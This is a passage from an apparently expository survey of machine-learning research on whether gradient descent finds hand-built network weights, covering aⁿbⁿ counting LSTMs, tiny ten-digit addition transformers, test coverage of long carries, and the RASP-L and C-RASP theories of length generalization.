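So far, the problem has mostly been reaching the correct weights. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied a case in which the usual training loss wouldn't favour the correct weights even if training reached them.

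Their network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory vector. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. Its task is to predict the next symbol in strings such as "aaabbb", which have n a's followed by n b's. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is fixed, because there must be as many b's as a's and then an end symbol.

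The hand-built LSTM has three memory entries, one of which goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. When that entry reaches zero, the network predicts the end. The network is correct for every n, and Lan and colleagues confirmed this for n up to 1,500. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The one with the lowest validation loss, whose longest training string had n = 21, was correct only up to n = 72 and got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right over the whole test range. It had learned to count, but imprecisely.

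On the training data, this network and the hand-built one had the same cross-entropy, 0.358. Another trained network, without early stopping, reached 0.357 although its test accuracy was only 65%. A perfect network can lose this comparison because of chance in the data. Suppose a symbol comes next in a fraction f of the training cases. Predicting it with probability q then gives an average loss of

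−f·log q − (1 − f)·log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = f. The strings come from a process that adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7, and the hand-built network predicts exactly that. In a sample of 950 strings, the actual fraction is almost always slightly different, so a network that copies the accident gets a lower loss.

Regularization is supposed to prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights, based on their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). But the hand-built LSTM needs large weights, mostly 127, to keep its gates fully open. With an input of only 5, the gate that preserves memory would keep 99.3% of the count at each step, and only about half after 100 steps. Both penalties therefore favour an imprecise counter. With the weakest L1 penalty that Lan and colleagues tried, the lowest loss they found near the hand-built weights was 250, compared with 17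 near the best trained network.

Lan and colleagues then replaced the penalty with description length, which counts the bits needed to write down the network plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. Each weight is stored as a fraction, so its length in bits depends on how simple the fraction is, not on how large the weight is. For example, 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.02234, stored as 1117/50000, takes 57. This objective reverses the ranking, giving the hand-built network a score of about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900. The hand-built weights also had the lowest score in the surrounding region that they searched.

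That search covered only two random directions around the network, so wrong weights that score better may exist elsewhere. Gradient descent also can't use description length, which changes in jumps as a weight varies.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran a more direct test. They started training from correct networks for six small formal languages. If training then moves to worse weights, the search can't be to blame, because it began in the right place. Most of their runs used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. When it could also change the architecture, the test loss ended up this far above the optimum, in percent:

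| | description length | L1 | L2 | no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The differences were much smaller when the architecture stayed fixed, which is closer to ordinary training. For aⁿbⁿ, every method stayed within 0.2% of the optimum. For matched parentheses, the standard methods ended 1.1% to 1.3% above it, compared with 0.1% for description length. Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent on three of the languages, and it also moved away from the correct weights and increased the test loss. The objective causes the failure in these cases, but the amount of harm depends heavily on how much of the network the search can change.

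Description length isn't a perfect objective either. For toy English, minimizing it replaced the hand-built network with a network less than half as long that gave some correct symbols a probability of zero.

### When gradient descent provably succeeds

Some results prove that training does find the right function. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, consider targets, which they call teachers, of the form

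f(X) = σ(V X S).

The columns of X are the input tokens. Each column of S averages the tokens at K positions, V is a linear map, and σ is a ReLU, a leaky ReLU, or the identity. One example is averaging the tokens at fixed positions that the network has to discover. Simple image-processing layers also have this form.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the loss down to the best possible value, and that the remaining gap after T steps is proportional to 1/T. Ten times as many steps therefore leave about a tenth of the gap. The proof has strong conditions:

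- The transformer has one layer, and its attention depends only on positions, not on what the tokens are.
- A single matrix replaces the separate query and key weights.
- The position encodings are orthogonal to each other, and the network keeps them separate from the tokens.
- During training, the input tokens are independent and normally distributed.
- The loss is the average over all possible inputs, as if the training data were unlimited.

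The last condition removes the problem of chance in the data, which caused errors in the LSTMs. The form of the target also makes the search easier, because each relevant position affects the output on its own, so paying more attention to any one of them lowers the loss immediately. With parity, the loss doesn't fall until the model uses all the relevant positions together.

In most of these tasks, no finite weights match the target exactly, because softmax always leaves a little attention on the irrelevant positions, but training still gets as close as needed. The reverse is true of parity, where Chiang and Cholak constructed exact weights but training does not come close to them.

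Training also converged as predicted in experiments with synthetic and real data that didn't meet all the conditions, so the result isn't limited to those exact conditions. But attention that depends only on positions can't look up a token by its content, which most of the programs described so far need to do.

### Data, objective or search

When correct weights exist and training returns others, there are three possible causes. The data may contain too little information to single out the right function, the objective may prefer other weights, or the search may not arrive. Hand-built weights help to tell these apart, because anyone can measure their loss on the training data and compare it with that of a trained network of the same architecture:

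| loss of the hand-built weights | likely cause |
|---|---|
| lower than the trained network's | the search did not arrive |
| higher than the trained network's | the objective prefers other weights |
| about the same | the data do not decide between them |

Parity with ε = 0 belongs in the first row, since the hand-built network's loss can be close to zero. The LSTMs trained with an L1 or L2 penalty belong in the second row. The best LSTM, trained without either penalty, belongs in the third, because an exact counter and one that fails at 73 a's perform almost identically on strings with at most 21.

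A tie can also occur because the architecture can't assign the right answer a probability much above 1/2. On long strings without layer normalisation, the correct parity network has a loss of nearly 1 bit, about the same as guessing, and more data wouldn't help.

The effects of the objective and the data are also hard to separate completely. The wrong LSTM had a lower cross-entropy than the correct one only because the sample was finite. With unlimited data, the true probabilities would have the lowest loss. More data of the same kind could remove the wrong LSTM's advantage, but very long strings would remain so rare that a counting error on them would hardly change the loss.

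For COGS, the training data are the best-supported explanation so far, because Wu and colleagues fixed most of the subject split by changing only the training examples. Nobody can yet make the loss comparison for Bruns's program, because it has no weights. Compiling it into the baseline's architecture would make the comparison possible, if the program fits.

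## How far apart are hand-set and trained networks on ten-digit addition?

For ten-digit addition, unlike COGS, people have published both hand-set and trained weights, in about forty small networks. AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's leaderboard, ranks these networks by their number of parameters, or separately adjustable numbers. In April 2026 its smallest hand-set network had 10 parameters and its smallest trained one had 62. Much of this difference has causes other than the need to learn the weights.

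### The rules and the records

A network must add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999 and get at least 99% of the test sums exactly right. It must have at least one attention layer and produce the answer in a decoder loop. Carrying must happen through this loop, so the code around the network may not pair up digits or track carries, and the network's own code may not loop over the digits.

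The board's hand-coded category accepts weights worked out analytically. Its trained category requires weights found by a general-purpose algorithm that would also work with other models and data. In both, a number used in several places counts as one parameter, and fixed position encodings don't count.

The challenge grew out of a test in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest network they could. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. The smallest trained network is now probably the 57-parameter one in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), though the April table lists only its 67-parameter predecessor. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set network with 5 parameters, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes. It passed the board's own test, and Ganesan submitted it. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 parameters, or 6 under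 a disputed count.

The investment firm Paradigm has since set up a similar competition with stricter counting. *About the Addition Competition* calls for a trained network, but none of its seven validation checks covers where the weights came from, so the ranking wouldn't separate hand-set networks from trained ones.

### Adding with five parameters

Any network that adds column by column has to bring together the digits in each column, add them, and compute whether there is a carry from the previous column. Ganesan's network does this with one layer and two attention heads. The input lists each number with its units digit first, followed by a 0.

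The position encoding repeats every 11 positions, so digit i of the first number, the second number and the answer all share an encoding, which aligns the columns. When the network is about to write digit i, its latest token has the encoding of digit i − 1. One head reads the positions with the next encoding, that of digit i, and averages the two digits in the current column. The other head reads the previous column, including the answer digit that the network has just written.

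The second head supplies the carry. Let s be the sum of the two input digits in the previous column and o the answer digit. By the ordinary rules of addition,

s + (carry in) = o + 10 × (carry out),

so s − o is 0 or −1 if the column passes on no carry, and 10 or 9 if it does. The network forms (s − o)/3 and compares it with 1.5. It never has to trace a carry back through earlier columns, because the digit it wrote already reflects whether one arrived.

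The network then gives each possible digit k the score

cos(ω(a + b + carry − k)), with ω = 2π/10,

where a and b are the digits in the current column. This works like a dial with ten marks, on which 12 and 2 are the same place, so the highest score goes to the last digit of the total. For 58 + 67, the steps are:

| column | current digits | s | o | s − o | carry | total | digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
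| units | 8 + 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| tens | 5 + 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| hundreds | 0 + 0 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer, 125, is written backwards. The five parameters are ω, the sharpness of the attention, the sharpness and threshold of the carry decision, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum.

Other hand-coded networks add without detecting carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes the board's 36-parameter entry, which writes the leading digit first. Its attention weights fall tenfold with each position, so every digit is scaled by its power of ten, and the network holds the whole sum as a single number. At each step it subtracts the value of the digits already written and picks the largest next digit that fits. The sum can have eleven digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven,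 so the network needs 64-bit arithmetic.

### Training 57 parameters

MicroAdder is closer to an ordinary transformer. It has one layer, one attention head and two hidden feed-forward units. Each token's vector has five entries, two for the digit and three for the position. The ten digits are evenly spaced along an arc of a circle, so three numbers (the radius, the starting angle and the step) define all their vectors.

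According to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, attention in the larger version averages the vectors of two matching digits x and y, and the height of that average on the arc encodes x + y. The two hidden units then detect whether the sum is 10 or more. This can't be the whole mechanism, because a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. In the 57-parameter version, according to Zarechnev, carries travel through the digits already written, much as in Ganesan's network.

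All 57 parameters started from random values, and the trained network got all 10,010 test sums right. Training took about five minutes on a single GPU. For most of that time the network got hardly any complete sums right, and then accuracy rose suddenly around step 44,000 of 60,000.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Long carries are very rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added carry-heavy examples early on and later phased them out. In the first version, these made up 30% of the examples, and the program removed them once accuracy passed a threshold. At higher shares, this rule caused a repeating cycle in which accuracy fell, the program restored the examples, accuracy rose, and the program removed them again. Zarechnev then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule.

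About one random start in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old recipe, while all three starts succeeded at 74 with the new one. If the chance of success were still one in ten, the probability of three successes in a row would be 0.001, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But Zarechnev changed the share and the schedule together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Zarechnev also names only one random start that works at 57 parameters, so we don't know how reliable training is at that size.

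A hand-coded network also helped with the design. Zarechnev wanted queries and keys to share weights, which saves parameters. The attention scores are then symmetric, meaning that the score from position i to j equals the score from j to i, so the head can't attend one step ahead without also attending one step back. A hand-coded 40-parameter network had solved this by rotating the queries. Zarechnev adopted the rotation and learned the angle during training, which came out at 28 degrees. This one parameter replaces 12 key weights. Parts of a hand-built construction can thus go into the architecture of a trained network, even if nobody expects gradient descent to find the construction's weights.

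### Why the ratio is a poor measure

Zarechnev calls the difference in size the "discoverability gap" and puts it at 1.43, the ratio of the trained network's 57 parameters to a hand-coded network's 40. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter network and 11.4 against Ganesan's. It rose because people found smaller constructions, not because the trained network became harder to find.

The gap also depends on how one counts parameters. The designer of the 36-parameter network gets 95 by counting every non-zero weight and 36 by leaving out weights that only copy a value. Variations on the design bring the count down to 28, about 22 or about 12, the last by not counting the token vectors. *TinyAdder*, the accompanying code, includes a 9-parameter version described as "pushing the rules" because it reuses the same few numbers throughout. Ganesan's agents reduced their network to one parameter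 by writing the other four into the code as constants, but a stricter count put the total back at five.

MicroAdder's parameter count is also low partly because of the counting rules. One table of ten numbers is used for three purposes but counted once. MicroAdder's position encoding is not counted because it is fixed, but its amplitude of 3.5 and slope of 0.15 are close to the 3.56 and 0.17 that an earlier version had learned. Zarechnev therefore removed four parameters from the count by fixing the encoding. Paradigm's rules count frozen parameters and most fixed tables stored with the model. Constants written directly into the code also appear to go uncounted under those rules.

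The architectures differ even more than the parameter counts suggest. The cosine in Ganesan's network handles the wrap-around at ten, which MicroAdder has to learn. The designer of the 36-parameter network doubts that training could find its weights, partly because hardly anyone trains in 64-bit arithmetic. Liu estimates in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that a recurrent network could do the task with fewer than ten parameters, since it needs little more than one unit for the digit and one for the carry. A parameter count of 5 or 57 therefore measures what is left to specify after the designer has chosen the architecture.

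None of these counts includes the work of finding the design. Zarechnev started from somebody else's 242-parameter network and reduced it to 57 parameters in twelve steps, often by inspecting the trained weights for parts that were idle or nearly identical. Some shortcuts worked only at certain sizes. For example, sharing one set of normalisation weights across the network worked when vectors had five entries but failed when they had six. The final figure reflects this search as much as the number of parameters gradient descent needs.

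A better comparison would keep the architecture fixed, as Chiang and Cholak did for parity. Somebody could start Ganesan's five parameters at random values, train them on sums, and count how many runs succeed. Since this architecture is known to be large enough, any failures would come from training.

### 10,010 tests for 10²⁰ sums

Ten-digit addition has 10²⁰ possible input pairs. The board tests 10,000 random pairs and 10 chosen ones, which include the longest possible carries. A perfect score on the 10,000 random sums is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.037%, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers, by the calculation used earlier for COGS. The 99% threshold is far looser, since it allows about 100 errors in the test itself.

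Random pairs are especially bad at testing long carries. For a carry to start in the units column, the two digits must add up to at least 10, which 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. To pass the carry on without creating one of its own, a column must add up to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs do. The probability that a carry starts in the units and runs through all ten columns is therefore

0.45 × 0.1⁹ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

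or 4.5 in 10 billion. There are 45 billion such pairs, but a set of 10,000 random tests has only about one chance in 220,000 of containing even one. For shorter carries, which can start in several places, the expected numbers are:

| columns the carry runs through, at least | expected number in 10,000 random pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 360 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0000045 |

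A network that handled carries through up to five columns but failed on all longer ones would have about an 80% chance of getting every random test right. Such a failure is realistic, because networks can learn short carries before long ones. *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a demonstration that sorts test sums by their longest carry, shows a small transformer learning single carries first, then double ones, and so on up to the longest in its training range. The ten chosen cases would probably expose this failure, but they can't show that a network gets all 45 billion sums with the longest carries right.

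Larger tests can also miss errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. For each number length, they examined 150 networks that had made no errors on two checks of up to 20,000 pairs each. On held-out pairs, 10 of the 150 networks for ten-bit numbers made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two failed on the same input. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten by random sampling, a tester would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the held-out set.

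They also prove that a little spare capacity can make it infeasible to rule out errors by testing. Adding one head and six entries per vector to their idealised transformer is enough to make it give a wrong answer whenever t chosen input bits match a particular pattern. There are 2^t such patterns and each faulty network fails on a different one, so ruling out all these networks takes at least 2^t examples. MicroAdder has little room for such an exception, but a slightly misplaced carry threshold might be enough to make it get some long carries wrong.

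For a hand-set network, an argument can cover cases that are impractical to test. Suppose Ganesan's network has written all earlier digits correctly. Then s − o can only be −1, 0, 9 or 10, and the threshold separates the first two from the last two. The total in the current column, including the carry, is between 0 and 19, and the dial gives the right digit for each of these twenty values. In the units column, the second head reads only the two zeros that follow the numbers, so there is no initial carry. Checking these 24 cases is therefore enough to cover all 10²⁰ pairs, because each digit is correct if the earlier ones are.

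The argument still has to account for soft attention, which gives some weight to the wrong digits. If the attention score is 60 times the cosine of the angle between two position encodings, the nearest wrong digits score about 9.5 less than the right ones. The leaked weight then changes a column's total by less than 0.01, and any change below 0.5 leaves the output correct. A proof for MicroAdder would need an equally exact account of how its trained weights handle carries.

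## Can a short program predict what a network will learn?

A small transformer can compute both parity and ten-digit addition with hand-set weights, but training finds working weights only for addition. To predict which tasks a transformer will learn, Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a trained transformer will probably generalize to inputs longer than any in its training data if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every input length. Later work supports the role of the restricted language much better than the role of program length.

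### The conjecture

It applies to decoder-only transformers that do almost perfectly at their training lengths. Such a network is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
- This computation has a short program in RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable".
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but goes wrong on other inputs.

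This is based on a simple model of training, in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training examples. Zhou and colleagues use the model only for prediction and don't claim that the trained weights resemble compiled ones.

RASP-L leaves out parts of RASP that seem hard to learn. Its numbers are 8-bit integers, and each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. Programs can compare two position numbers or move one step forward or back, but can't do any other arithmetic with them, because position encodings that support such arithmetic on 20 tokens may not support it on 50. The restriction rules out the decoder program for reversing a string, which reads from position 2s − 1 − m. Unlike in RASP, heads in RASP-L can return the largest or smallest selected value as well as the average.

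Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks for which they could write short RASP-L programs and three for which they could not. They scored an answer as correct only if every token was right.

| task | short RASP-L program? | result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| find the most frequent letter | yes | trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
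| copy a string without repeated tokens | yes | trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| sort numbers | yes | trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| copy a string of only two kinds of token | no | fails at 50 |
| addition | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| parity | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The restriction on positions affects the two copying tasks differently. If no token repeats, the network can find its latest output token in the original string and write the token that follows it. When tokens repeat, the latest one occurs in many places, so the network has to calculate which occurrence it has reached.

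Diversity mattered too. Counting didn't generalize at all when every training example had the same length.

Another experiment tested the "shortest program" idea more directly. A transformer was trained to say whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. A network could ignore those five bits and still get every training example right, and a rival theory by Abbe and colleagues predicts that it will. The shortest RASP-L program checks all 20 bits for a 0, because ignoring some positions would take extra code. The trained transformer got every test example right, including those whose only 0 was among the last five bits.

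Seven tasks is a small sample, and the "no" entries in the table mean only that Zhou and colleagues found no short program. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable in general, as they acknowledge. They also can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will generalize.

### Rewriting the task

The conjecture also suggests a remedy for failures, which is to change the format of the task until it has a short program. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a marker, called an index hint, before each digit and wrote the answer backwards. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

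`a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9`

To add the units, the network finds the two earlier digits marked b, which requires no arithmetic on positions. Writing the units first makes carrying easier, because the network can compute each carry from the digit it has just written, as Ganesan's five-parameter network does.

The hardest tests were 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With hints and reversed answers, most runs were perfect once the training numbers had more than about 40 digits, but no run generalized when the hints were kept and the answers were in the usual order. The usual order also has a RASP-L program, but it is much longer because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column. Training was also slower with the usual order.

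Zhou and colleagues made the usual order learnable by changing the data instead of the format. They picked a carry length at random and then a sum with a carry of that length, so that long carries were common in training. The networks then generalized even to the longest carries. The task was therefore still learnable with a longer program, but the choice of examples mattered more.

For parity, they had the network write out intermediate steps. The input 00110 becomes

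`a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 > + c - d +`

where + means even and − means odd. The network starts with +, then writes the marker of each 1 followed by the updated parity. Each step needs only the previous sign and the next marked 1. When training went up to length 30, some runs were perfect at length 50, and when it went up to 40, all of them were.

Intermediate steps can also make results worse. For the most-frequent-letter task, Zhou and colleagues tried steps that look natural to a person but need a more complicated program than the original task. Training slowed, and even the final answers got worse. The conjecture predicts this, but the common advice to have models "show their work" does not.

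### A theorem about an ideal learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program can solve a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, and replaced training with an idealised learner.

For each n, this learner is given the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. From all the transformers with room for n tokens that reproduce those answers exactly, it selects one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for position-dependent attention, but it doesn't include width.

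The theorem concerns tasks that one idealised transformer can do at all lengths while using position only through repeating patterns (such as odd and even positions) or fixed distances (such as the previous token). For these tasks, once the maximum training length is large enough, every network the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to twice that length. The proof works by elimination. Because the complexity score stays bounded, the learner can choose among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner drops it once the training lengths include that input.

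Every C-RASP program qualifies, even if it also uses position in these two ways. The theorem doesn't require the program to be short.

Huang and colleagues also prove that copying arbitrary strings does not qualify. They split the input into two halves of N tokens each. In a transformer restricted in this way, the heads can only collect totals over a fixed number of groups of tokens, so the second half can receive at most C·log₂ N bits of information about the first, for some constant C. That many bits can distinguish at most N^C different first halves, but there are 2^N binary strings of length N. Addition fails for a similar reason. Ganesan's network is not a counterexample, because its position encoding repeats every 11 positions, which limits it to ten-digit numbers.

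Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them at lengths up to 150. The results matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs, and failed on the other four, which they proved have none. But they tried a series of training settings until one did well at lengths up to 100, so a success shows that some setting generalizes, not that a typical one does.

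RASP-L and C-RASP give different predictions for one of the four failures. The task is to say whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. RASP-L seems to allow a very short program for this, which finds the largest position number among the symbols other than e and reads the symbol there. If so, the failure is a counterexample to the original conjecture, and C-RASP gave the better prediction.

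Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether it has a C-RASP program. Researchers who can't find a program can therefore tell whether none exists or one is just hard to find. The paper illustrates this with two languages that look almost identical, one made of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other of strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize well on only one of them.

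Let the height be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. A bbaa block takes the height from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0, while an ab block takes it from 0 to 1 and back. The four steps of bbaa therefore never occur in an ab block, and a program can count each of them separately. The steps are in the right order if each count is always at least as large as the next, and the first is never more than one ahead of the fourth.

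The blocks ab and aabb both start by going from 0 to 1. An ab block adds to the count for that first step but not to the count for the second, so it can hide a later mistake. In "ab" followed by "aababb", the second step happens twice in one block, but the totals could still come from a valid string. Only one of the languages is in C-RASP, and it is not this one, so no other counting trick works either.

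### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem establishes that generalization begins at some training length, but does not give that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that for C-RASP programs of depth two or more, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the program's size.

The proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as x² + y² = z². A C-RASP program of depth two can check whether the counts of different symbols in a string solve a given equation, so it accepts some string only if the equation has a solution. A learner can distinguish this program from one that rejects everything only by seeing a string that encodes a solution. If there were a formula for how long such a string might have to be, trying all strings up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since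 1970 that no method can determine this for every equation, so no such formula exists.

The result holds even for a perfect learner that sees every string up to the chosen length, so better training can't overcome it. But it is a worst-case result. For programs of depth one, Chen and colleagues had already found a bound that grows only polynomially with the constants in the program. For transformers that round their numbers inside attention as well as outside it, which is closer to real hardware, the paper proves that a length exponential in the program's size is enough and sometimes necessary.

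Even in these cases, a short program doesn't guarantee that a network can learn the task from short examples. The paper describes experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums, but training on 30 digits allowed some generalization to 60.

### Why markers help, and where they stop helping

The same framework explains why index hints work. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) identify two operations that long computations need but C-RASP lacks: copying text that contains repeats, and finding the latest of several entries for the same item.

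Markers that each occur at only one place solve the first problem. To solve the second, Kraus and colleagues have the network record changes instead of values. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and the log contains 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. Changes to 1 outnumber changes from 1 by one, so the cell now holds 1. The network can find this value by counting, without finding the latest entry.

With both methods, an idealised learner similar to the one above can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalise to longer computations, but the supply of markers must grow with the size of the problem. With a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee covers only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however many intermediate steps the network writes. Earlier papers argued that intermediate steps let transformers solve problems beyond TC⁰. Some weights do make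 this possible, but with a fixed set of symbols the theory cannot guarantee that a network trained on such problems will generalise to longer inputs.

Transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and permutations didn't generalize to longer chains of steps. Markers and logs of changes improved the results.

### Hundreds of random programs

Two master's theses at the University of Washington tested program length on a much larger set of tasks. Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined RASP-L operations automatically and kept the shortest program for each distinct behaviour, which gave 1,382 tasks on strings of bits. Cheng then trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. The transformers were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy at other lengths was close to zero, and Cheng concluded that the conjecture is wrong.

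However, the experiment tests something different from the conjecture, which is about programs that predict the next token. Cheng's programs produce one output for each input position, all at once, but the networks had to read the whole input and then write the outputs one by one. To write the fifth output, a network must find the fifth input token, and it must also stop after the right number of tokens. Both require the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids, so many of these tasks may have no short next-token program. Cheng's version of `select` also lets a position read from later positions.

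In one of Cheng's comparisons, on the most-frequent-letter task, a network that wrote the answer once scored 98% at lengths 41 to 50 and 92% at lengths 91 to 100. When it had to repeat the answer once per input token, it scored 0% at both. Fixing the output length in advance brought the scores back to 93% and 90%, so the network had learned the right letter but not when to stop. The same correction rescued only about 13% of the 137 tasks, and adding markers didn't help the rest. Cheng's result is good evidence that a short RASP-L program for the whole output is not enough, but it leaves the original conjecture largely untested.

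*Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers* (Hong, 2025) used the same 137 tasks to test whether shorter programs are easier to learn. Hong added up the loss over training, which gives a lower total for tasks that a network learns quickly. The total had no clear relation to how deeply the program's operations were nested. The kind of operation mattered more. Tasks that use `select` averaged 2.83 and the others averaged 1.83, although there were only 12 tasks without `select`. Hong suggests that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a preference for simple programs, since the networks learned nearly all of them.

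An appendix to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that short programs are easy to learn. A small transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations, and training doesn't favor the short program until following it improves the loss. The paper's theory predicts that an ordinary transformer can learn the parity of all its input bits, although RASP-L has no short program for it. Hahn and Rofin's successful runs on short strings fit this prediction and don't contradict the conjecture, which is about longer inputs.

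### Which rules do the examples teach?

Shaw and colleagues developed ALTA partly to find out why training fails on a task for which somebody has written a working program. ALTA uses the same layer repeatedly, which gives it loops, and the feed-forward part of that layer is a list of if-then rules. One of its parity programs goes through the string from left to right. If a position is not finished but its left neighbour is, it combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit and marks itself finished. For the input 101, the values are:

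| | position 0 | position 1 | position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last position holds the answer, 0 for even. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on some training example. If the program isn't minimal, the examples leave part of it undetermined. The researchers remove whatever isn't needed for the training set and check whether the remaining program still works on the test set.

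They compared three parity programs, using strings of up to 20 bits for training and 21 to 40 bits for testing:

| program | layers for N bits | what the minimal version gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| left to right, finding the neighbour by its position number | N − 1 | strings of more than 20 bits |
| left to right, finding the neighbour by its distance | N − 1 | nothing |
| count the ones, then look up whether the count is odd | 1 | strings with more than 20 ones |

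The counting program has separate rules for each possible count, and no training example uses the rules for counts of 21 or more. The first program needs a position number for every token, and no training example uses position numbers above 20. The second program uses the same few rules everywhere.

Shaw and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce a program's intermediate values as well as its answers, which they call trace supervision. They trained only the feed-forward part and compiled the other weights. The networks generalized just as the minimal versions predicted, so trace supervision works for parity if the program's rules carry over to longer strings. This agrees with a theorem in the paper, which shows that the compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum of this kind of training if and only if the rules are minimal. At such an optimum, slightly changing any single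 weight increases the training loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches that optimum.

With ordinary training on inputs and answers alone, every transformer tested behaved like the counting program. It could handle somewhat longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than it had seen in training. This counts against the idea that training finds the shortest program, because the minimal counting program has 31 rules and the best left-to-right program has only 7. However, the counting program needs just one layer, so the number of steps predicted the result better than the number of rules.

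ALTA's addition program takes N + 2 layers to add N-digit numbers. Its minimal version for numbers of up to three digits works for numbers of any length, so in principle sums of numbers that short contain all the information needed to learn the program.

SCAN is a harder case. This benchmark tests translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP, with test commands that combine familiar words in new ways. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. The compiled network gets the whole dataset right. The minimal version also gets every example in the hardest test sets right, so the training examples exercise all the rules. Yet transformers trained in the ordinary way generalized poorly, and adding layers didn't help, even with 256 in the encoder and 256 in the decoder.

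A lack of relevant examples therefore doesn't fully explain the SCAN failure. The examples determine the program's rules if the learner is also given the intermediate steps, but many other programs may fit the inputs and answers alone. The method can't show whether the trained networks failed because of this ambiguity or because gradient descent couldn't find the long program, which takes up to 512 layers. It also requires a working program to start from, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for avoiding them.

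### How many examples does a program need?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues try to connect program size with the number of training examples. Their result concerns a learner called guess-and-check:

1. Draw every weight at random from Q allowed values.
2. Run the network on all the training examples.
3. If it makes no errors, stop. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

Suppose a small transformer, the teacher, carries out a C-RASP program, and the learner uses a larger transformer with L layers and width d. The larger network computes the same function if M of its weights take particular values, some copying the teacher's weights and others keeping the rest of the network from interfering. The remaining weights can be anything. The chance of drawing such a network is at least

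Q^(−M).

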